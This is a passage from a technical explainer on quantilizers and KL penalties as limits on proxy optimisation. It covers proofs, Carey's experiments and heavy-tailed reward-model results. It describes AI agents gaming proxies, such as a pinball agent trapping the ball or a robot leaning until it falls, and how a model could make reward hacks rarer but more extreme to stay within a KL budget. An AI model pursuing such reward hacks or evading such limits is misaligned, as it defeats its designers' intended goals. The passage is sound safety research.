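| 0.1 | Trades aggressively 99.9% of the time, crash 0.1% | 6.09 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.10 |
| 0.01 | Trades aggressively 99% of the time, crash 1% | 6.94 | 11.0 | 20.0 | −4.05 |
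| 0.0001 | Always causes the crash | 100 | 1,000 | 1,999 | −900 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.5 removes the index fund, and reducing it to 0.1 removes careful trading. Both steps raise the true value, because they mostly replace a mediocre plan with a better one. Below 0.1, only aggressive trading and the crash are left, so reducing q further just moves probability from aggressive trading to the crash. The quantilizer starts to do worse than the trader when q falls below about 0.03.

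At q = 0.0001, the quantilizer manipulates the market every time, as a maximiser would, but it can still choose only plans that the trader might choose. Suppose a fifth plan scored 1,000 but had no chance of occurring to the trader. A maximiser that found this plan would choose it, but a quantilizer never would, however small q was. This rules out both dangerous and brilliant plans that the trader would never think of.

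### Why the hidden cost is at most 1/q times larger

The guarantee holds because the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Then Q(a) = P(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and Q(a) = 0 for actions below it. An action at the cut-off keeps at most P(a) before the division by q, so its Q(a) is also at most P(a)/q.

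Because the hidden cost c is never negative, we can multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q by c(a) without reversing the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the trader's expected hidden cost, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

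At q = 0.1, the cost in the trading example rises from 0.2 to 2.0, which is exactly this limit. All the hidden cost comes from the two plans that the quantilizer keeps, and both become ten times as likely. At q = 0.01, the cost is 11, well below the limit of 20, because the crash becomes 100 times as likely but aggressive trading becomes only about ten times as likely.

The same inequality limits the chance of any particular disaster. If c(a) is the probability that action a causes the disaster, the two sums are its overall probabilities under the quantilizer and under P. If the trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. The designers don't need to know which actions would cause the disaster, or even to have thought of it, as long as the trader really is that unlikely to cause it.

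If the trader's average hidden cost is no more than k, the guarantee can also be written in terms of true value:

average V under the quantilizer ≥ average U under the quantilizer − k/q.

Designers can't calculate k directly, because they don't know c. They have to argue that the people they trust rarely do things much worse than the proxy suggests. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Nobody told the trading agent not to crash the market, but the trader hardly ever crashes it.

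Carey extends the proof to proxies that sometimes understate true value, provided they never do so by more than some amount b. In that case c can be negative, but c + b can't, so the inequality applies to c + b. Subtracting b again gives

expected hidden cost ≤ k/q + b × (1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.2, q = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the limit rises from 2 to 6.5. If the proxy could understate value by an arbitrarily large amount, there would be no guarantee for q below 1.

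### Why no other rule does better

Taylor's other main theorem concerns designers who know almost nothing about the hidden cost. They know that it is never negative and that it averages at most k under P. In this situation, no rule that limits the worst-case expected cost to k/q achieves a higher expected U than the quantilizer. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any rule S, and find the action a* that S makes most over-represented compared with P. Let t be the multiple, S(a*)/P(a*).
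2. By the same argument as before, the expected hidden cost of S is at most t × k.
3. The cost can actually be that high. Suppose a* carries all the hidden cost, with c(a*) = k/P(a*). The average under P is then k, which fits what the designers know, and the average under S is S(a*) × k/P(a*) = t × k.
4. To keep its worst case within k/q, a rule therefore can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely.
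5. To get the most U within that limit, give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then do the same for the next, until the total reaches 1. Under any other allocation, moving some probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one would raise U, or at best leave it unchanged if the scores were tied.

The allocation in the last step is the quantilizer. The next table compares it with other rules for the trading plans, with k = 0.2.

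| Rule | Largest increase in any plan's probability | Worst-case hidden cost | Average U | Actual average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10 times | 2.0 | 6.09 | 4.10 |
| Best of 10 plans | 10 times | 2.0 | 5.05 | 3.40 |
| Always trade aggressively | 10.01 times | 2.0 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Index fund 96%, crash 4% | 404 times | 81 | 5.00 | −35 |

Best-of-10 selection has almost exactly the same risk of a crash as the quantilizer, but it yields less benefit because about 35% of the time all ten plans are index funds or careful trading.

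The last row is the mixture an aspiration-based agent would choose if it compared mixtures by their KL divergence from the trader. The quantilizer's limit rules out this mixture because the limit applies to each plan separately.

An agent that always traded aggressively would earn the highest true value in the table. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that agent's average U is lower than the quantilizer's and its worst case is very slightly higher. It does well here only because the crash carries so much of the hidden cost. If aggressive trading carried all of it, the quantilizer would average 4.10 and the always-aggressive agent 4.00.

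This helps answer a question in LessWrong's index about why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. If designers know only the average error, removing the top-scoring plans gives up some U without improving the worst case, because the errors could just as well be in the plans that remain. But designers often know more. Extremal Goodhart gives them some reason to suspect the highest scores, and in the trading example, excluding the crash would raise the true value from 4.10 to 5. The theorem shows that quantilizing is the best response when designers know only the average error, so it's a weaker argument for quantilizing when they have good information about where the proxy fails.

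Carey uses the theorem to criticise a common compromise, in which an agent takes the action with the highest sum of its proxy score and a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. Such an agent tends to settle on one action. If the demonstrators would take that action one time in a million, the agent makes it a million times as likely, and its worst-case hidden cost is a million times k. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the hidden cost has no upper limit. It also has no upper limit under any rule that might take an action the demonstrators never would.

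Each value of q gives the highest possible U for its own worst-case cost. Varying q therefore gives the best available trade-offs between the two, but the theorem provides no way to choose among them.

### An adversary who sets the errors

Taylor later reinterpreted the quantilizer as the best strategy in a game. The agent treats U as an estimate of V, and knows only that the average absolute error of this estimate under P is at most k. The agent chooses a probability for each action, and an adversary then sets V to make the outcome as bad as possible.

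The adversary would never make an action better than its score, because this would use up part of the permitted error to help the agent. All the errors are therefore overestimates, and c is never negative, so in this version the designers don't have to defend the assumption about c separately. They must still limit the average size of the errors. If they limited only the net average, the adversary could offset large overestimates with equally large underestimates.

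The adversary can hide the most harm in rare actions. An action that P takes one time in ten thousand contributes very little to the average error, so its hidden harm can be enormous. With k = 0.2, the adversary could give a hidden harm of 0.4 to the index fund, 0.5 to careful trading, 2 to aggressive trading or about 2,000 to the crash. A maximiser is the most vulnerable, because it puts all its probability on the plan where the adversary can hide the most harm. A quantilizer limits how much more likely a rare plan becomes than it is under P, so the adversary gains less from attacking rare plans.

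In Taylor's game, the agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Taylor proved that its best strategy is either to quantilize with some value of q or to do nothing if no quantilizer guarantees a positive result. For the trading plans:

- With k = 0.2, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees an average V of 4.10.
- With k = 1, it is q = 0.5, which guarantees 1.62.
- With k = 3, even imitating the trader guarantees only −0.69, so the agent should do nothing.

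Assuming that an adversary chooses the proxy's errors helps find a strategy that works wherever the errors are. This assumption will often be too pessimistic, because there usually isn't an adversary in practice.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* applies the idea to hiring a teacher by measured performance. If the pool of applicants contains only a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance", the school can choose at random from everyone above some threshold instead of taking the top scorer, who may have cheated most. But if teachers responded to the hiring rule by all exploiting the measure as much as they could, the amount of counterfeit performance would no longer be fixed, and the guarantee would no longer follow.

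*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that has no trusted source to imitate. Some states of its world are corrupt, meaning that the agent observes a false reward there. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and m of the N states that pass are corrupt. The agent ends up in a corrupt state with probability m/N, so its expected true reward is at least

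δ × (1 − m/N).

If δ is 0.9 and 10 of 1,000 passing states are corrupt, this is 0.891. A maximiser could do far worse, because a corrupt state might have the highest observed reward and a true reward of 0.

The agent is protected here because high-reward states with accurate rewards greatly outnumber those with corrupt rewards. But it has to visit every state before it chooses, which would be dangerous if some states did irreversible harm. A quantilizer that imitates a careful person doesn't need to explore this way.

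### Could a quantilizer build a maximiser?

MIRI argues that Armstrong's objection to satisficers doesn't carry over to quantilizers, because maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If building a maximiser is very unlikely under P, a quantilizer will rarely choose it.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten-million chance that the trader would build a powerful maximiser to do the trading. This plan would presumably rank near the top on U, so the quantilizer would keep it. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would have only a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it. The guarantee covers any harm the maximiser went on to do, because that harm counts as part of the hidden cost of building it.

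MIRI makes the same argument about other strange plans. An AI system with the goal of curing cancer might lower cancer rates by giving people another terminal illness. A faulty goal could give this plan a very high score, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to adopt it if cancer researchers hardly ever did anything like it. A quantilizer would also be unlikely to seize control of resources if doing so were rare in the base distribution.

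This answer is better than the one available for a satisficer, but it depends entirely on the plan being rare. Nothing in the quantilizer's design discourages building a maximiser, and with a small enough q it would do so every time. The plan might also be less rare than it seems. If the trusted source were a software engineer who often wrote optimisation programs, delegating the task to such a program could be ordinary.

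### Restricting only some effects

The basic quantilizer limits how far each action's probability can depart from its base probability, even in respects that nobody worries about. MIRI mentions a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in a restricted domain without requiring low impact overall. The aim is to get more of the benefit of maximising without a proportional increase in harm.

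For example, suppose each of the trader's orders consists of a stock and an amount, and the designers are confident that any hidden cost depends only on the amount. The agent could draw the amount from the trader's distribution, then buy whichever stock has the highest expected utility for an order of that size. If the trader chose evenly among 1,000 stocks, some orders would become 1,000 times as likely, but the expected hidden cost would stay the same because the distribution of amounts wouldn't change. This holds only if the designers are right that the choice of stock doesn't affect the hidden cost.

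## When does the quantilizer's guarantee fail?

The quantilizer's guarantee fails or becomes useless when the proxy can badly understate the value of some actions, when the agent makes a long series of linked choices, or when the trusted source often does harm or can't do the task. The few experiments on quantilizers also show that a learning system may follow the rule only roughly.

### When the proxy understates value

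Taylor's theorems assume that the hidden cost is never negative. Carey dropped this assumption and studied what the paper calls a robust reward problem. As before, the agent knows only that the hidden costs average at most k under P, which here describes human demonstrations. It tries to maximise true value in the worst case. The best rule depends on which errors the proxy can make.

| How far the proxy can overstate value | How far it can understate value | Rule with the best guarantee |
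|---|---|---|
| Any amount | A limited amount | Quantilizing |
| A limited amount | Any amount | Imitation or maximising |
| Any amount | Any amount | Imitation |

To see why quantilizing loses in the second row, suppose the proxy never overstates a plan's value by more than L. A maximiser is then guaranteed a true value of at least the highest U minus L, and an imitator is guaranteed an expected true value of at least the average U minus k. For the trading plans with k = 0.2, the guarantees are as follows.

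| Rule | Guaranteed V | If L = 10 | If L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader | 2.31 − 0.2 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 6.09 − L | −3.9 | −994 |
| Maximise | 100 − L | 90 | −900 |

The quantilizer does badly because k limits only the trader's net average hidden cost. With L = 10, the quantilizer's two plans could each be 10 worse than they look while index funds and careful trading are each about 0.89 better than they look. The trader's average hidden cost is then still 0.2, because the trader mostly chooses index funds and careful trading. The quantilizer has discarded those plans, so its hidden cost is the full 10.

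Carey proves that no rule can beat the better of imitation and maximising here. Any rule amounts to imitating P with some probability λ and doing something else the rest of the time. The errors could cost the other part the full L, so the rule's guarantee is at most

λ × (imitator's guarantee) + (1 − λ) × (maximiser's guarantee),

which can't be higher than the larger of the two.

If the proxy can err by any amount in both directions, every rule except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. A rule that differs from P must take some action more often than P does and another less often. Suppose aggressive trading does 10,010 of hidden harm and holding an index fund has 2,000 of hidden benefit. The trader does the first with probability of about 0.0999 and the second with probability 0.5, so the harm and benefit cancel out on average (0.0999 × 10,010 ≈ 0.5 × 2,000). A quantilizer with q =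 0.5 trades aggressively twice as often and never holds the fund, so it loses about 2,000 on average. If both errors were a million times larger, the trader's average would stay the same, but the quantilizer's loss would be a million times larger.

Designers can restore the guarantee by assuming, as in Taylor's later game, that k limits the average size of the errors and not just their net average. But this is a strong assumption for actions with large and unpredictable effects, because k would have to cover unexpected benefits as well as harms.

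*When to use quantilization* doubts that the second row of Carey's scheme describes real AI systems, because their actions could do astronomical harm. For a fully general, autonomous system, it favours the third row, where imitation is the only option. Quantilizing might still suit a narrower task if being somewhat better than a person is enough, if people express everything important through the proxy or their own behaviour, and if the system won't make large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy also has to rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation.

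These guarantees are for the worst case, and designers who knew more could choose better. As in the earlier heavy-tailed example, an agent that knew how the errors were distributed could work out the best score to aim for without needing randomness. But one answer to the 2023 forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* warns that small mistakes about the distributions can sometimes change the result a lot.

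### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 by changing the goals of three standard simulations. In each, the agent received a proxy and a set of human demonstrations, and Carey measured its true performance separately.

| Simulation | Demonstrations | Proxy | True value | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car in a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
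| Hopper: a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forwards | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball: an Atari game | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The maximisers were reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. All three got high proxy scores but low true value. The quantilizers, like those described earlier, imitated only the top-scoring demonstrations. The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

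The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three simulations, but the maximisers were fairly easy to beat. An agent that imitated all the demonstrations also avoided the worst tricks. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper clearly beat that imitator. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in the other two simulations the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks seems too generous.

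The results also don't match the theory very well. Pinball was the only simulation with a guarantee, because the penalty for trapping the ball could only lower the score. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where the proxy could be too high or too low. People who leaned further forwards tended to hop better, so selecting for lean gave the robot better examples to copy.

The number of examples may matter too. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Pinball. In Pinball, a smaller q didn't reliably raise the proxy score, which suggests that the program did not imitate the best games. If so, the Pinball results provide little evidence about the theorem.

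Carey notes that other researchers had independently arrived at the same method for planning with a learned model of the world, using the model's predictions as the proxy, but that they didn't analyse in much detail why it works. Direct tests of quantilizers since 2019 seem scarce, so Carey's mixed results remain some of the main evidence.

### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no single action more than 10 times as likely as it is under P. If it quantilizes again at every step, each step can add another factor of 10. A sequence of n actions can therefore become up to

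(1/q)^n

times as likely as it was for the trusted source. For five steps with q = 0.1, this is 100,000.

Suppose a trader can crash the market only by placing five particular orders in a row, and has a 1% chance of placing each. The trader does this once in ten billion attempts. If all five orders rank in the top slice, the quantilizer places each with a probability of up to 10%. No single order looks especially unusual, but the whole sequence can happen as often as once in 100,000 attempts.

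| Number of steps | Largest increase if q = 0.1 at each step | q needed at each step to keep the total increase to 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 0.1 |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10^100 times | 0.977 |

The factor compounds only when harm depends on the combination of actions. If each of the five orders did separate damage that depended on that order alone, the expected total damage would be at most 10 times the trader's. Taylor considered repeated choices of this kind, in which both utilities and costs add up.

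Another solution is to quantilize once, over complete plans. The agent would choose from the top 10% of hundred-day trading records drawn from P, so no record would become more than 10 times as likely as under P. But this loses most of the benefit. If daily scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, choosing from the top 10% each day gains about 1.75 a day, or 175 over a hundred days. The hundred-day total has a standard deviation of only 10, so choosing from the top 10% of complete records gains about 17.5. This helps explain why MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

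Quantilizing each action separately produces very different behaviour from quantilizing over whole policies. According to another answer to the question about cutting off the upper end, a chain of 100 actions at the 99th percentile isn't a policy at the 99th percentile. If a person's choices were independent, they would have a 10^−200 chance of making 100 in a row from their own top 1%. Leaving the human range this way might be useful, according to the same answer, because some tasks require it, but the usual guarantee no longer applies.

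### Limiting time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different remedy in a 2018 post listed on LessWrong. Her model treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. Importantly, the model assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the states the agent visits, with each time step weighted the same way as for rewards.

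The order in which the agent visits the states then doesn't matter, only how much time it spends in each. If the trusted source's average penalty is at most k, the agent can guarantee an average true value of

average reward − k × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the trusted source's time there),

where early steps may count for more than later ones. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy makes this as large as possible. If a trader spends 1% of the time heavily in debt, an agent that spends 10% of its time there has a ratio of 10, whether it runs for five steps or five thousand.

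An agent may have to pass through poor states to reach good ones, so this policy can't just keep to the top fraction of the trader's states. Like a quantilizer, it generally has to act partly at random. But Kosoy shows that with the usual exponential discounting, the policy can choose actions based on the current state alone, and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Computing this cautious policy is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximising.

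The assumptions are hard for a powerful agent to meet. The number of states must be finite, and the agent must know how its actions affect them and how often the trusted source visits each one. If harm depends on five orders in a row, the state has to record the last five orders. With 1,000 possible orders, that alone makes 10^15 states. Kosoy did not cover agents that must learn how their world works, leaving them for later research.

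*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also attaches errors to states, but it needs no trusted source. As described earlier, its agent explores everything, picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The paper's full guarantee assumes that:

- the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes;
- only a small share s of states are corrupt;
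- good states are common, so that for every δ, at most a share δ of states have a true reward below δ.

At least 1 − δ of the states then pass the threshold, and at most s/(1 − δ) of those are corrupt. Since a corrupt state may be worth nothing, the expected true reward is at least

δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ)).

This guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √s, where it equals (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should set δ at about 0.97, and it gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. If 10% are corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.47.

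The paper acknowledges that outside toy problems, agents usually can't stay in any state they like, so they need a policy for moving between states. Picking at random from high-scoring policies may not help, because thousands of them could pass through the same corrupt state. The paper's general version therefore groups states so that no two groups overlap and some policy earns its reward fairly evenly across each group. It then chooses a policy with probability proportional to the size of its group. But if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, δ has to be close to zero, which makes the guarantee close to zero too. The paper calls this version unsuitable for practical use, since the agent would first have to evaluate every possible policy.

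A small simulation tested the simple version on a grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles. The corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0, and each good tile was worth 0.9. A standard reinforcement learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, although every threshold admitted the same two tiles and an exact random choice between them should have averaged about 0.45. The program presumably followed the rule only approximately, as Carey's later program did.

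### When the trusted source isn't safe

The guarantee limits a harm's probability only relative to the base distribution P, so it's weaker when the harm is more likely under P. If that probability is q or more, the guarantee doesn't rule out the quantilizer causing the harm every time. For example, if P is a trader's usual mix of plans, and the highest-scoring tenth of them mislead clients, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will mislead clients every time.

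Ordinary actions can also have such large effects that a small increase in risk is unacceptable. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when some ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a laboratory's experiments might each have a one-in-100,000 chance of releasing a dangerous virus, which would do 10 million units of harm. The average hidden harm is then 100 units per experiment. With q = 0.1, the guarantee only limits expected hidden harm to 1,000 units per experiment, which could easily exceed anything the laboratory gains by choosing better experiments.

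It isn't obvious how to obtain P. The natural approach is to train a model to predict what a person would do. But a very accurate model might predict one action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could create variety by asking the model what the person would do if the options came in a different order, or if the room were slightly warmer. This seems workable in many cases, since people often miss a good plan only because it didn't occur to them. It can go wrong when the change affects which choice is right, as a warmer room does if the decision is whether to wear a coat.

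### Tasks that people can't do

A quantilizer can make rare successes more common, but it also makes equally rare disasters more common. According to the answers to the 2023 forum question, quantilizing is fine for stacking blocks. The problem arises with tasks like curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI, where a human would hardly ever produce a plan that worked. Designers who want such a plan want the agent to do something unlikely, so they can't also restrict it to likely actions.

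Suppose one in a million of a human researcher's plans would succeed. The designers then need a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, even if the proxy recognises success perfectly. This can make any harm up to a million times as likely. A disaster caused by one plan in ten million could have a 10% chance, and one caused by one plan in a million could become certain. The guarantee is reassuring only when serious harms are much rarer under P than successes, and we may have little reason to expect this for tasks far beyond human ability.

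A post from 2021 in LessWrong's index, by a user called itaibn0, presses a more general objection. It argues that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimiser whose output can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long. With q = 0.1 that is 3.3 bits, and with q at one in a million it is about 20. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose the best strategy that fits in n bits has about a 1 in 2^n chance of turning up at random. A quantilizer with a q slightly smaller than 1/2^n then chooses only strategies that score at least as well, so it does no worse than the optimiser.
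2. Suppose a program lists random strategies in a fixed order. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 1/2^n, so the first of these probably appears within the first few multiples of 2^n entries. Its position in the list takes only about n bits to write down. An optimiser that outputs the position therefore does no worse than the quantilizer.

Both halves leave out a few extra bits needed to describe the program. The post's author sees quantilizers as a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with that approach.

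The equivalence seems roughly right, but the conclusion depends on which strategies P contains. If P consists of random motor commands, almost every entry makes a robot twitch on the floor. The quantilizer would need a minuscule q to make a cup of coffee, which would have it choosing from an enormous range of possible behaviour. Suppose instead that P comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would then succeed every time, if the proxy ranked the successes first. The corresponding optimiser can use its two bits of output only to choose between four attempts by a simulated person. That is a much tighter restriction than letting a superintelligence send its operators any two-bit message. The two designs could still differ in safety if the optimiser's search found some way to affect the world other than through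 its output.

A quantilizer gains little from each extra sample, since ten bits of selection require about 1,000 samples from P and 20 bits require about a million. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) applies this to a language model that imitates people, and doubts that quantilizing could compete with training a bigger model for longer. Designers could instead ask the model to imitate an unusually capable person, but this means drawing from a riskier class of actions and makes the model more likely to imitate a deceptive AI. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant for cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little selection, and expects an unsafe base distribution to be a bigger problem than the number of samples needed from a safe one.

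## Does a penalty for leaving a trusted policy do the same job?

Developers commonly train language models with a KL penalty, which also keeps an agent close to its base distribution. But the penalty limits the agent's average departure, not the departure of any single action, so a rare disaster can become much more likely with very little increase in the penalty.

### The exponential rule

The penalised agent chooses the distribution Q that maximises

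λ × (average U under Q) − KL(Q‖P),

where λ sets how much the proxy counts against the penalty. The solution is to multiply each action's base probability by e^(λU) and rescale:

R(a) = P(a) × e^(λU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(a) × e^(λU(a)).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof:

1. Taking logarithms of the rule gives λU(a) = ln(R(a)/P(a)) + ln Z.
2. Substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into ln Z − KL(Q‖R).
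3. The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second is smallest, at zero, only when Q = R, so R is the best choice.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the same formula from the resources that thinking uses. Their agent starts with habits P and uses resources when it departs from them, like an antelope that has to pick an escape route before the predator arrives. They assume that the resources needed to narrow down the possibilities depend only on probabilities, add up over successive steps, and are greater for less likely results. Making an event of probability p certain therefore takes resources proportional to −ln p, and moving from P to Q takes an average amount proportional to KL(Q‖P). The parameter λ is larger when thinking uses fewer resources. At λ = 0 the agent acts on habit, and as λ grows it approaches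 a maximiser.

On this reading, the agent is restrained only while computing power is scarce, like the earlier mail sorter on its slow machine. A designer can avoid that problem by setting λ as a fixed penalty, which a faster computer doesn't change.

In language-model training, P is the model before reinforcement learning, and U is often the score from a reward model trained on human judgements. Developers usually write the penalty with a weight β, which is 1/λ. The reward model learned from texts much like those the original model writes, so its scores should be most accurate for such texts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty the most common solution to errors in such a proxy, but notes that it also limits how much the model can learn. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022)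 interprets the formula as a belief update, with P as the prior and e^(λU) as the weight of the evidence.

### The penalty and the quantilizer compared

The next table applies the exponential rule to the four trading plans.

| Agent | Chance of a crash | KL divergence (nats) | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (λ = 0) | 0.01% | 0 | 2.31 | 2.11 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.0002 | 2.35 | 1.98 |
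| λ = 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.05 | 3.70 | −9.4 |
| λ = 0.0865 | 32% | 2.3 | 33 | −283 |
| λ = 0.1 | 63% | 5.2 | 64 | −569 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.3 | 6.09 | 4.10 |

At λ = 0.05, the agent seems to behave almost like the trader, but it is 130 times as likely as the trader to crash the market. The quantilizer's KL divergence is more than 40 times as large as this agent's, but nearly all of it comes from trading aggressively instead of holding index funds or trading carefully. An agent that raised U as far as possible with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, 2.3 nats, would cause a crash about a third of the time.

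No positive λ improves on the trader here, though that isn't true of every proxy. In the earlier railway example, the same rule raised V for a while when the crash started out rare.

The two differ because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, whereas the penalised agent also responds to the size of their scores. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that if two outputs are equally likely under P, the penalised agent favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of e^(λ × the gap between their scores). If the crash scored 10 instead of 100 and had the same true value, the agent with λ = 0.05 would make it only 1.5 times as likely, and V would be 2.17, slightly better than the trader's. If it scored 200, the agent would choose it 66% of the time. The quantilizer would behave the same way in all three cases, because the crash would still rank first.

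A limit on KL divergence restricts how likely a disaster can become, but the restriction weakens quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a small KL divergence implies a small chance of reward hacking if the reference policy also rarely hacks. The reference policy must hack very rarely for this to hold. With a budget of 0.05 nats, a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance under P can reach a probability of about 1.3%. If its chance under P were a million times smaller, it could still reach about 0.3%. With a quantilizer, the maximum probability would also be a million times smaller.

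Designers can get a firmer limit if they know the range of U. The exponential rule never makes an action more than e^(λ × range) times as likely, so the expected hidden cost can't exceed that multiple of the trader's. In the trading example, the range is 99, and λ = 0.0233 limits the increase to 10 times, as the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does. But the penalised agent then averages a U of only 2.45, while the quantilizer averages 6.09. One plan's very high score widens the range, so λ has to be small, and the agent then favours better ordinary plans only slightly.

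### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues show that when U has no upper limit and a heavy tail, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

They construct such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the agent raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t to 10/t. Those scores then contribute at least 10 to its average score. The penalty depends on how rare they were under the trusted policy. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t was 1/t³, with an exponential one, where it was e^(−t).

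| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can keep the same gain while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and the divergence still shrinks towards zero. With the exponential tail, the divergence settles at about 10 nats. For heavy-tailed scores, Z in the exponential rule is infinite for every positive λ, so there is no best policy, because another policy always scores better.

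If the true value V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can't change V's average much. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when errors give the proxy U a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U but an average V no higher than the original model's. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of V.

The result is much better when V and the error are independent and both light-tailed. If V also has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. When both follow a standard bell curve, the exponential rule raises the average of each by λ, with a divergence from the trusted policy of λ² nats. Raising the average of V by 2 therefore requires a divergence of 4 nats, and raising it by 3 requires 9.

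The problem also arises without a KL penalty. An earlier result by Kwa and colleagues shows the same split between heavy and light tails when an agent accepts only options that score above a threshold, which they suggest could model a satisficer. A quantilizer also selects by threshold, so it would lose its benefit too as q approaches zero. But if the proxy never understates value, a quantilizer with a fixed q keeps its limit on hidden harm, however heavy the tail is.

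### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used them to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distributions of scores mostly looked like bell curves. Starling's results for random strings were ambiguous, but the chat model's texts are a more realistic test.

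Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token strings that Starling rated highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time, and otherwise copied the chat model, would diverge from it by about 13.4 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. With the same divergence, a quantilizer could choose from roughly the top one in 600,000 of the chat model's texts. These strings therefore could not produce the large reward gain at little divergence that the theorem describes, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

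Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the penalty works, because the errors probably aren't independent of V. Other researchers have found that optimising a reward model too far lowers true performance, which the theorem for independent, light-tailed errors would rule out. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on V. Texts that exploit the reward model may have features that people dislike.

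They also doubt that training would usually find the low-divergence policies in their proof. If developers fix the weight of the penalty, the reward and the divergence may well both keep growing, so V could still rise. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme its hacks are. To score higher within the budget, it can make the hacks more extreme and offset the added divergence by making them rarer or lowering quality. Once hacks supply most of the reward, lowering quality loses less reward than making hacks rarer. The argument is informal, and they call the outcome likely rather than certain.

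Capping the reward would prevent the unlimited case, and some game-playing systems clip rewards to between −1 and 1. But a cap can be a mistake. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalising large increases more heavily

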